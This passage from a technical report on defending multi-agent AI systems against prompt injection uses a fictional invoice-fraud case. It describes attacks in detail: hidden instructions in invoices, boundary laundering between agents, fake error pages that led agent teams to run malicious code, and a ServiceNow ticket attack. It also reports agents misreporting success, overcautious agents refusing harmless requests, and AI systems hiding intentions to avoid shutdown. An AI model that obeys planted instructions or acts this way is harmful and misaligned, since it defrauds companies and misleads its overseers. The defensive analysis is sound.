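4. The interpreter tags every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the tags, they record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from which, so it knows that an account number taken from an email came from an email.
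5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policies. A policy could allow payments only to accounts that came from the supplier file and send everything else to a person.

The hidden text in the invoice can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it can do no worse, because the program is already written and nothing in the email can add a step to it. The policy on accounts would stop a payment to the wrong account. A wrong amount could still get through unless the company also wrote a policy on amounts.

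Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo, but they didn't consider prompt injection fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users will tire of repeated requests to approve exceptions. Willison is enthusiastic about the design but shares that worry.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, which may just mean that the benchmark's fixed attacks are too weak for newer models. The experiments ran without any policies, so they tested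 the separation of plan and data but not step 5.

CaMeL makes agents substantially less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

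CaMeL was also significantly slower than lightweight filters and prompt-based defences in *ToolFence* (2026), which notes that CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. Planning ahead is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because almost anything may appear next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. Invoice processing suits CaMeL better than most work because the steps are nearly always the same.

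Multi-agent systems have a further gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. It accounts for every attack in the remaining 0.2%. In a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, they asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The instruction never reached the orchestrator's privileged model. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into a task for a notification agent, whose privileged model treats its tasks as the user's own words. The notification agent followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

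The Dalby Paper fraud crossed from the reader to the records agent in the same way. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each task into an instruction and sealed values. The instruction may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the sealed values. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

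### The Rule of Two

Most companies won't rebuild their agents around a custom interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a team can apply on paper. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

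An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable way to check them.

The rule is based on the idea that a serious attack needs several steps to succeed. To steal someone's correspondence through an email assistant, an attacker has to get text to the assistant, reach the private messages and send them out. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack, even if the model is fooled. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients. Each option removes something users want, and Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule. Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

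Applying the rule to one agent at a time misses the invoice fraud, because each agent passes. The reader agent handles untrusted input but can't change anything. The records and payment agents have sensitive access and can change things, but neither reads email.

In Alhindi's accounts-payable team, all five agents follow the rule individually, but four break it once the check accounts for the links between them. The check maps which agents can pass text to which others, directly or through a shared tool, and traces where untrusted text and private data can go. It flags an agent as breaking the rule if both can reach it and it can also change something.

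Alhindi then attacked the team while it was running, using an email much like the Dalby Paper invoice, with a genuine invoice and a note with instructions for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved the invoices with the old account on file, but the next payment would have used the new one.

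To fix this, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program without a model that returns only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the invoice company's problem, though it involved a single malicious email and one weak model. The parser works because paying an invoice takes only a few fixed fields, so it wouldn't help an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

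### Filters that look for hostile text

A filter reads incoming text and removes or flags whatever looks like an injection. It may be a small classifier or another large model. Filters are popular because a company can put one in front of an existing agent without redesigning anything, and they can do well in tests with a fixed set of attacks.

Real attackers can reword a message until it gets through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the rewording with a program in which a model proposes new injections based on the best attempts so far, and the only feedback is whether each one worked. Several filters that had looked almost perfect let many more of these attacks through. Designs that restrict what an agent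 may do generally resisted attacks better, although many of the ten defences compared were either insecure or made agents less useful.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work much more often when the user leaves the choice of action open. The orchestrator is therefore safer asking the reader agent for an amount and a due date than telling it to do whatever the invoice requires.

Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That seems right for a filter that is a payment system's only protection, but a filter that is one layer among several still makes an attacker work harder. Newer models are also difficult to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the company's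 filters on, and fewer than one in a thousand succeeded with them off. However, the testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would fare against a determined attacker who adapted to them.

### Human approval and tired reviewers

An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends one wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and suggests ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. At the invoice company, an agent can read invoices without approval, but a change of bank account clearly needs it because the change is rare, it redirects every later payment, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back.

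The directorate also says that designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has accepted a false account as "verified" has no reason to request approval. The rule therefore belongs in the gateway's code, where an email cannot change it.

Reviewers get tired, and approving a request without reading it provides little protection. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests in Anthropic's earlier account and 97% in its August 2026 figures. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to review more carefully when requests are less frequent and cover more.

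A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not protecting their own code, so people with more at stake might do better. The classifier also missed 17% of cases in an earlier Anthropic test, which used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

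OWASP's fifth playbook is about this problem. Its proactive step has seven measures:

- rank the review queue by risk, using a trust score for the AI;
- approve low-risk actions automatically and keep people for high-impact ones;
- limit the number of notifications;
- set thresholds for how often agents may send notifications and requests;
- have two agents verify any change an agent makes to its own goals;
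- give reviewers short explanations of the AI's decisions;
- spread the work evenly among reviewers.

The detective step adds logs that nobody can alter, a record of when reviewers overrule the AI, and alerts for requests that a reviewer first refused and later approved under suspicious conditions.

Anthropic's figures support the measures that reduce the number of requests, but the trust score and the explanations are riskier. The Dalby Paper change would have scored as low-risk because it concerned a known supplier and an ordinary sum, and an explanation written by the reader agent would have repeated the claim that finance had confirmed it. A fixed rule that sends every account change to a person is safer than a score. The reviewer should see the original email next to the old and new account numbers. The thresholds also need care, because a fraudster could send hundreds of trivial requests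 to hide the one that matters. The system should hold the excess requests rather than approve them without review.

When a supplier's bank account changes, the employee has to phone the supplier on a number from an old contract, because a forged invoice can look perfect even when checked carefully on screen. If five suppliers change banks in a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take less than an hour in total.

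### Permissions for the invoice agents

With these measures, the invoice company could give each of its four agents its own key and have the gateway check every call.

| Agent | May do | Has no access to | Limits in code | Needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Assign tasks from a fixed list | Mailbox, supplier file, bank | Can't change permissions or write free text into a task | To add a new type of task |
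| Reader agent | Open one email and its attachments | Supplier file, bank, internet | Returns supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and due date; new sandbox for each email | When the email contains anything besides an invoice |
| Records agent | Read the supplier file, propose changes | Mailbox, bank | Every proposal carries a source label that the agent can't edit | For every change of bank account, after a phone call |
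| Payment agent | Pay a supplier by supplier number | Mailbox, changes to the supplier file | Amount must match the order; token valid for one payment; daily cap | For the first payment to a changed account, and above €25,000 |

Under these permissions, the hidden text in the Dalby Paper invoice still reaches the reader agent and may fool it. But the agent's report has no field for a new bank account, and the gateway rejects a sentence in a number field. If a request to change the account reached the records agent some other way, the change would wait for the phone call. A fooled reader agent could still report a false amount, but the payment tool would compare that amount with the order.

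This restriction creates manual work for the company. When Dalby Paper really does change banks, the agents can't handle it, so an employee has to read the email, phone to confirm the change and approve the new account. The security of this process then depends on whether the employee takes the phone number from the old contract or from the email.

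## How can agents be kept from misleading one another?

The reader agent did send the report of a "verified" new account for Dalby Paper, and nobody altered it on the way. Even if the invoice company had encrypted all traffic between its agents and required a digital signature on every message, the reader would have signed the false report with its own key, the orchestrator would have found the signature valid, and the records agent would have stored the fraudster's account.

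A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but a compromised agent still has its key and can sign harmful messages. So besides authenticating messages, the company has to limit what one agent's message can make another agent do.

### What message authentication prevents

In mutual authentication, two agents prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything else. Each sends a certificate, a file in which an authority both accept links a name to a public key. Each then signs fresh data with the matching private key, which an impostor who has only copied the certificate can't do. The agents also agree on a key to encrypt the rest of the conversation. Each message carries a serial number so the recipient can reject duplicates, which means someone who records a genuine order to pay Dalby Paper can't reuse it the next day.

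This stops a rogue program from posing as the agent that approves payments, one of OWASP's scenarios. Without this protection, any program that can reach the payment agent over the company's network could give that agent tasks.

Authentication is harder between companies, which may not accept the same authority. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which uses decentralised identities and audit logs anchored in a blockchain to hold agents from different operators accountable and revoke their access. Ordinary certificates are enough for four agents in one company. According to the survey, coordinating agents securely at scale without assuming they are trustworthy is still an open problem.

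### How a false message spreads through a team

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on teams of agents built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A typical AutoGen team had an orchestrator, agents that browse the web and read files, an agent that writes code and another that runs it. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page, which the researchers had written to look like an error report. The browsing agent passed the fake error to the orchestrator, which treated it as a status update from another agent. The team then tried to fix the problem by running a program that gave the attacker control of the computer.

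The web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the set-up, averaged over two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. Older injection templates, which address the agent directly, succeeded in at most 1%. The reported averages for the web attack may be too low, because the simple mean of the paper's per-model rates is higher for four of the five set-ups, in one case 77% instead of 58%.

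The models' own caution gave little protection. When the researchers directly asked GPT-4o teams to run a malicious program, none did. When the request arrived through a web page, GPT-4o teams ran the program in 58% to 90% of cases. One agent's refusal protects a team only if it changes what the other agents do. In one AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce the malicious program, but the file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noted in the code that it was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it.

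Those models are now old. The closest test with newer ones is the multi-agent version of AgentDojo by Peters-Gill and colleagues, although it uses planted instructions and not false error reports. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
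| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

Flash Lite probably wasn't wary of attacks. It failed at most ordinary tasks, so it would also have failed at many of the attacker's tasks. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are more encouraging, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale tests with adaptive attacks in which every frontier model tested was vulnerable to some attacks.

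### Warning the agents

One remedy is to tell every agent to distrust suspicious messages. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured the drawbacks of this approach. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent an instruction that would lead to an explosion if the others cooperated. They tested five OpenAI models under five conditions, running 36 simulations for each combination.

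In two conditions, every agent's prompt contained general safety instructions. In two others, every agent had a "vaccine", a false memory of safely handling a different malicious message. Each defense had a passive version, which only encouraged refusal, and an active version, which also encouraged agents to warn the others. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied.

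| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented explosions in about 11% more of the simulations, but agents refused far more harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o followed 92% of harmless requests without the instructions and 17% with them. At the invoice company, a records agent like that would refuse many genuine requests just because they were unusual.

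Vaccines do not appear to make agents less cooperative, but the evidence that they work is weak. The active vaccine did better than the instructions, but the difference is within the margin of error. The passive vaccine made no difference to GPT-4o mini, which caused an explosion half the time with or without it. Even with the best defence, one simulation in ten ended in an explosion. The attacks were also simple, and following odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

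Peigné and colleagues also noticed that agents mostly reworded the malicious instruction when they passed it on. A filter that recognises the original wording could therefore miss the version the next agent receives.

### ServiceNow's agents

A commercial product had a similar weakness. ServiceNow sells software for handling requests inside companies, such as IT support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when one can't complete a task alone. AppOmni, a security company, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorises tickets and one that can read, create and change records.

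1. A user who could create tickets, but couldn't read other people's, filed a ticket with instructions for AI agents in its description.
2. An administrator asked the categorising agent to process the ticket.
3. The categorising agent couldn't carry out the instructions itself, so the platform found the records agent to do it.
4. The records agent copied confidential text from someone else's ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

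The agents ran with the administrator's privileges because the administrator had started the conversation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got the agents to email data out and to give a user the administrator role.

The attack relied on default settings, which automatically put agents that a company publishes to the same channel on the same team and make each "discoverable" by the others. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behaviour and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, who discovered the problem, told The Hacker News that it "isn't a bug in the AI" (*ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked*, 2025).

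AppOmni recommends requiring a user's approval before powerful tools run and splitting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. The company has a commercial interest here, since it announced a product against such attacks in November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025), but customers can change both settings without buying it.

### Limits on who may contact whom

Four agents have twelve possible one-way connections. The invoice company needs six of them, from the orchestrator to each of the other agents and back, and its gateway can block the other six. If the reader agent is fooled, it then can't contact the payment agent directly.

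The Dalby Paper fraud would still work, because it used only connections that the company needs. The false account reached the payment agent through the supplier file, so a map of connections has to include shared files and databases.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved a more general limit. They considered teams in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools. Every agent runs CaMeL, so outside text can't change that agent's own plan. Suppose the team has at least two agents, one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data, and agents can freely include results in their requests. Then there is always some user request that lets the untrusted data change what the team does:

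- If the agent with the tool has a child, it can put the data into the child's instructions.
- If it has a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can put the data into the agent's next instructions.

The proof shows that a company can't solve the problem just by removing connections if the remaining messages can contain anything, though it doesn't show that such requests are common.

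It is also unclear which layout is safest. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, cites research showing that a network's structure affects how harm spreads through it. *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of six models with different roles, connections and memory designs on three benchmarks of harmful requests. The layout that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another, and a system's performance on its task didn't predict its security. A company therefore has to attack its own layout to find out how safe it is.

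### Structured messages

The gateway can require every message to fit a form, like the reader agent's report with its five fixed fields. Each field should accept as few values as possible. For example, a supplier number from a fixed list is safer than a supplier name, because an attacker could write a sentence in the name field.

Error reports need a fixed format too. The attacks by Triedman and colleagues worked because agents passed on an error in free text and the team adapted to it. If the reader agent can only choose from a few codes, such as "file unreadable" or "no invoice found", a false error can at worst produce the wrong code. The orchestrator could then send the email to an employee instead of trying to solve the problem.

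The disadvantage is that the team can no longer improvise, and the ability to improvise is a large part of why people use agents. This may not matter much for routine work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

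Requiring messages to follow a fixed format limits what they can contain but doesn't make them true. *APPA* (2026) makes this distinction in its design for a single agent, which starts a temporary branch of itself to read untrusted text. The branch can return its answer only in a fixed format. The agent's design treats checking the answer's meaning as a separate task, because a fraudulent amount can still fit the format.

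### Trust labels that travel with the data

Some messages have to include free text, such as a customer's complaint. That text can carry a trust label so that the receiving system treats it as data rather than instructions. In the simplest scheme, every value is labelled either "internal" or "external", and anything derived from several values gets the least trusted label among them. For example, the amount on a supplier's invoice is external, so a report that combines it with an internal order number is also external, as is any task in which the orchestrator quotes the report. The software that manages the supplier file can then refuse an external account number until an employee has confirmed it.

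Software outside the model has to enforce the label, as multi-CaMeL does, because the next model may not respect a label that is only written into the message. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested a marker that distinguished text written by agents from the user's words. Neither the marker alone nor traditional defences alone were enough to stop injections from spreading between agents.

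Even then, untrusted data can influence which of several planned steps an agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. If the company plans to pay urgent invoices today and others next week, a fraudster can mark an invoice as urgent to get it paid today.

Labels also tend to spread to so many tasks that they stop being useful. If the orchestrator reads one external report, a strict rule would label every task it writes afterwards as external, and employees would have to approve all of them. *APPA*'s temporary branches avoid this because only the branch, not the original agent, picks up the lower label.

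Finally, every component has to preserve the label. *CONTINUITY* (2026) argues that controls that are each reasonable can still fail as a chain, as when an email's destination comes from an untrusted invoice. It proposes giving each control a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. At the invoice company, the database could guarantee that it stores each account number with its label, and the payment tool's contract would list that as an assumption. If a software update would drop the labels, the two contracts would no longer match, which would reveal the problem before any money moved.

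Contracts don't help if a component is dishonest. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that defences such as CaMeL and Progent assume that tools behave as described. A malicious PDF reader could return a false amount with a correct label.

### Permitted sequences of agent calls

A company can also decide in advance which agent calls may follow which. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, which confines an ordinary program to the paths a policy allows so that an attacker can't divert it.

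ControlValve, which Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed in October 2025, applies this to multi-agent systems. It first generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents, along with rules for when each call is acceptable. While the agents work, it blocks any call that isn't in the graph or breaks a rule.

At the invoice company, the graph could permit "read invoice, match order, pay" and "read letter, phone supplier, change account". It would leave out "read invoice, change account", the sequence the fraud needed.

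A fixed order of steps does not protect a system if it already includes the dangerous one. Triedman and colleagues attacked one AutoGen set-up that called its agents in a preset rotation, so there was no orchestrator for the false error to redirect. The web attack still succeeded in 58% of runs on average, presumably because the agent that runs code got its turn anyway. The graph therefore needs conditions on risky steps, such as requiring a record of the phone call before any change of account. Writing a good graph is feasible for invoices but much harder for open-ended research, where nobody knows the right sequence beforehand.

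### Delegation that can't widen privileges

In the ServiceNow test, the ticket's author had few privileges, but the ticket's text ended up directing agents with administrator privileges. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent that reads should not inherit the authority of an agent that acts.

One way to do this is with a delegation token. The person or program that starts a job signs a list of what the job may do. Each agent can remove permissions from the list when it passes the job on, but can't add any. The token for the Dalby Paper invoice might permit the agents to read one email, look up one order and pay Dalby Paper up to the amount of that order. When the orchestrator asked the records agent to change the account, the supplier file's software would have rejected the request because the token didn't list account changes.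 A token for categorising one ticket would also have stopped ServiceNow's agents from opening another, even though the administrator was allowed to read both.

After several handovers, the job has only the permissions that every agent in the chain left on the list. This rule should apply to the job, not to the agents' standing permissions, because the orchestrator has no access to the supplier file. If its own permissions set the limit, no task it passed on could update the file, even after the phone call.

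The company must also control who can start each kind of job. If an incoming email could automatically start an "account change" job, the fraudster would get a valid token for it.

### Trust scores

A trust score is a number that rises when an agent's work proves correct and falls when it doesn't. Other agents, or the gateway, can use the score to decide how much to check that agent's messages.

Scoring agents on their past behavior would have done little against the invoice fraud, because the danger came from new text. If the reader agent had reported 999 invoices correctly, it would have had an excellent score when the fraudster's invoice arrived as number 1,000. An attacker who controls an agent can also have it behave well for months to earn a high score.

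Scores are safer when they can only add checks. A company could review more of an agent's work after two wrong reports, but still require the phone call for an account change even when the agent requesting it has never made a mistake.

### Agreement among several agents

Another approach is to have several agents check the same decision and follow the majority. Suppose three agents check every change of bank account, and a fraudster fools each of them 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

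3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If the three checkers always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single checker. If they behave as a single checker in half of all cases and independently in the other half, the majority is wrong 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of the time.

| How the checkers fail | Majority of three | Majority of five | Approval by all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
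| Independently | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Together in half of cases | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding checkers helps a lot only in the top row. In the middle row, even a thousand checkers couldn't reduce the error below 5%. Requiring all three to approve also delays more honest suppliers. If each checker independently rejects 5% of genuine changes, a majority vote rejects 0.7% of them, while requiring unanimous approval rejects 14%.

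Copies of one model are likely to be near the bottom of the table. They have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Randomness in word choice makes their answers differ a little, but they all have the same weaknesses for hidden text to exploit. The copies usually read the same invoice too. A failure rate of 10% may mean that one invoice in ten fools nearly every copy while the other nine fool none, in which case voting barely helps. Giving the copies different roles doesn't remove their shared weaknesses. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes systems in which "challenger" agents question the others' claims, but a challenger that runs on the same model may believe the same false invoice.

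Models from different companies should fail together less often, but the benefit varies, so a company can't assume that using two providers gives it two independent checks. In the web attack by Triedman and colleagues, MetaGPT teams ran the malicious program in 90% and 88% of cases with OpenAI's two models, but in only 14% and 2% with Google's. With AutoGen's main orchestrator, the gap nearly disappeared for Google's larger Gemini model, which ran the program in 88% of cases.

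Voting is weaker still if the attacker controls some of the voters. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studied systems in which a manager agent gives the same subtask to a group of agents and combines their answers, for example by having a model summarise them. Malicious agents that refined their false answers against a simulated copy of the system defeated existing ways of combining answers in up to 100% of attempts.

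Wang and colleagues propose SecMAS, a defence that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how similar each pair of answers is. It then selects the answer most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. SecMAS withstood every attack in their tests, including ones designed to defeat it, and was about as useful as other methods when there was no attack.

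SecMAS depends on most of the agents being honest, and would be a poor fit for the invoice company. If three honest checkers all read the hidden text in Dalby Paper's invoice, it could compromise all three, and their false answers would agree. Similarity of meaning is also a worse test for bank details than exact comparison, because two reports that differ by one digit mean nearly the same thing.

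### Checks that don't use a model

The most useful checker to add may be a non-AI one, such as a phone call. Suppose the invoice company keeps its three partly correlated checkers, which approve 6.4% of the fraudster's changes, and adds a call that misses 20% of frauds for unrelated reasons. If a change must pass both the existing checkers and the call, only 1.3% get through (0.064 × 0.2). Adding two more copies of the model instead would have reduced the figure only to 5.4%.

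The phone call helps because it doesn't depend on the text that fooled the agents. A program that checks a payment against the supplier file lacks this independence once the false account is in the file.

Mathematics has an unusually strong check on agents' claims. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Martin and four co-authors at Anthropic describe an experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared repository. Because the agents all ran the same model, an early version of Fable 5.2, they could all have accepted the same faulty argument, but Lean would still have rejected it.

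The experiment also limited how agents could reach one another. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without internet access and could connect only to a gateway. The gateway passed requests to the shared repository and to a database where agents claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led, and the other 999 expected it to give them work. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.

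Martin calls this a toy experiment, and it didn't test the agents against fraudsters, who had no way to send them anything. One agent's mistake could also reach hundreds of others through the shared notes. Lean can reject a false proof, but it can't detect misleading notes or harmful commands, so the classifier was still necessary.

No program can give the same kind of proof that Dalby Paper has changed banks, but the invoice company can ask its bank whether the name on the new account matches the supplier's. The hidden text can't influence the bank's answer, although a fraudster with an account under a similar name might still pass the check.

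## How does a security team notice that an agent has been compromised?

Suppose the fraudster opens an account in the name of "Dalby Papers", the account passes the bank's name check, and the payment agent starts sending money to it. The invoice company will probably find out when the real Dalby Paper asks why nobody has paid its bills. To find out sooner, the security team needs records that link each payment to whatever caused it, and a way to find the few suspicious records among thousands of harmless ones.

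### What to record

In the original fraud every log entry was accurate, but nothing connected the entries. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents, and monitoring of an agent's internal operations as well as its inputs and outputs. The invoice company's log should contain:

- every prompt and every answer, with the version of the model and of the prompt template
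- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- every write to memory, with the old and the new value
- every message between agents
- every delegation, with the permissions that went with it and their expiry
- every change to an agent's privileges or identity

Each log entry also has to name the agent that acted, whoever asked it to act, and the employee or outside event, such as an email, that started the job. Naming only the orchestrator isn't useful, because the orchestrator requests every action.

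A log of this kind is a provenance record. If the company had kept one during the original fraud, the entry for the false account could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Record | 48213, 14 May, 10:42:07 |
| Start of the job | Email 7719, from outside the company |
| Action | Change of bank account, supplier 4471 (Dalby Paper) |
| Agent | Records agent, signing with its own key |
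| Request | Message 48211, from the orchestrator |
| Permission | Standing right to edit suppliers |
| Human approval | None |
| Old and new value | Account ending 4410; account ending 9027 |
| Source of the new value | Attachment to email 7719, through the reader agent's report (48209) |
| Agent's stated reason | "Verified change of bank account" |
| Fingerprint of record 48212 | 9c1f…e07a |

The source line reveals the fraud because it shows that the "verified" account number came from an attachment and that nobody approved the change. Ordinary code can fill in that line by searching everything the agents read during the job for the same number, since agents copy account numbers exactly. A judgement such as "urgent" has no exact match, so the log can only list what the agent had read before making it.

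OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software, has conventions for naming such fields for model calls, tool calls and agent invocations. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so field names could change between versions. The recommended default was also not to capture the text of prompts and answers, since it may be sensitive or very long. A company that keeps this default would know that the reader agent called a model at 10:41, but not what text the invoice contained.

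### Protecting the log

Agents shouldn't write their own logs. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The directorate recommends isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

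Even an agent that can only add log entries is a risk, because hidden text can control what it writes. The gateway should therefore write the log from the calls it handles. It can still store the agent's explanation in a separate field, labeled as a claim.

Hashes help the security team detect later changes to the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and each record includes the hash of the one before. If someone edits record 48213, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 48214. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company should also copy the latest one to a separate system every few minutes. These measures can't detect an entry that was already false when the gateway wrote it.

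The volume of logs is a practical obstacle. At 40 kilobytes each, 50,000 model calls a day come to 2 gigabytes, most of it repetition because an agent's code sends the model the whole prompt again at every step. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that this data is often loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight, which makes useful signals hard to extract. It recommends storage-efficient logging. The company could store each distinct piece of text once and refer to it by its hash.

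The complete log is also a good target for thieves, because it contains suppliers' bank details, employees' names, and any password that passed through a prompt. The gateway can remove passwords before writing to the log. The company can limit who may read the full text, and delete that text earlier than the links between records. Deleting the text after a week would be too early, because a fraud like this one may take more than a month to discover.

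### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a rule that raises an alert whenever some condition holds. The invoice company could start with these:

- A supplier's account changes during a job that began with an email.
- A payment goes to an account that changed within the past month.
- Two suppliers have the same account number.
- An agent requests a tool that isn't on its list.
- One agent approves a request that another has refused.

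Rules take little computing power to run, and whoever receives the alert knows exactly why it went off. The first rule would have caught the Dalby Paper fraud before any money moved. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and attackers can work around the ones they know about. If the company reviews payments above €25,000, a fraudster who finds out will send invoices for €24,000.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

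A baseline detector learns what an agent usually does, such as how many calls it makes, at what hours and in what order, and flags large departures. It can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, if the records agent normally changes five bank accounts a month, the detector would flag a night when it changes forty.

The detector would probably have missed the Dalby Paper fraud, because one false change among five genuine ones is a small departure from the baseline. A baseline also becomes outdated when the company switches to a new model, and if an attacker was already active while the detector was learning, the detector will treat the attack as normal.

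### Purpose compared with action

Some detectors compare what an agent is doing with what it is supposed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends flagging cases where an agent's observed behaviour differs from its stated intentions, and checking its current objectives against an approved specification before it acts.

A useful detector takes the purpose of a job from the event that started it, rather than from the agent's own statement. The records agent would have said that it was storing a verified account change, and it then stored an account change, so its actions would have matched its statement. But the purpose of the job was to pay an invoice, which does not involve changing a bank account.

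Comparing what an agent says with what it does still helps when the agent conceals its actions. The directorate says that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown.

### A second model as reviewer

A company can also have another model read the log and judge whether anything looks wrong. This model can handle situations that no rule covers and explain why it flagged something.

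The evidence is mixed. The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent blocked many more dangerous commands than human testers refused. But *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found that models were poor at spotting other agents' mistakes. It tested 25 detectors on 17,180 steps from teams of agents built to solve escape-room puzzles, where each step could be labeled right or wrong automatically.

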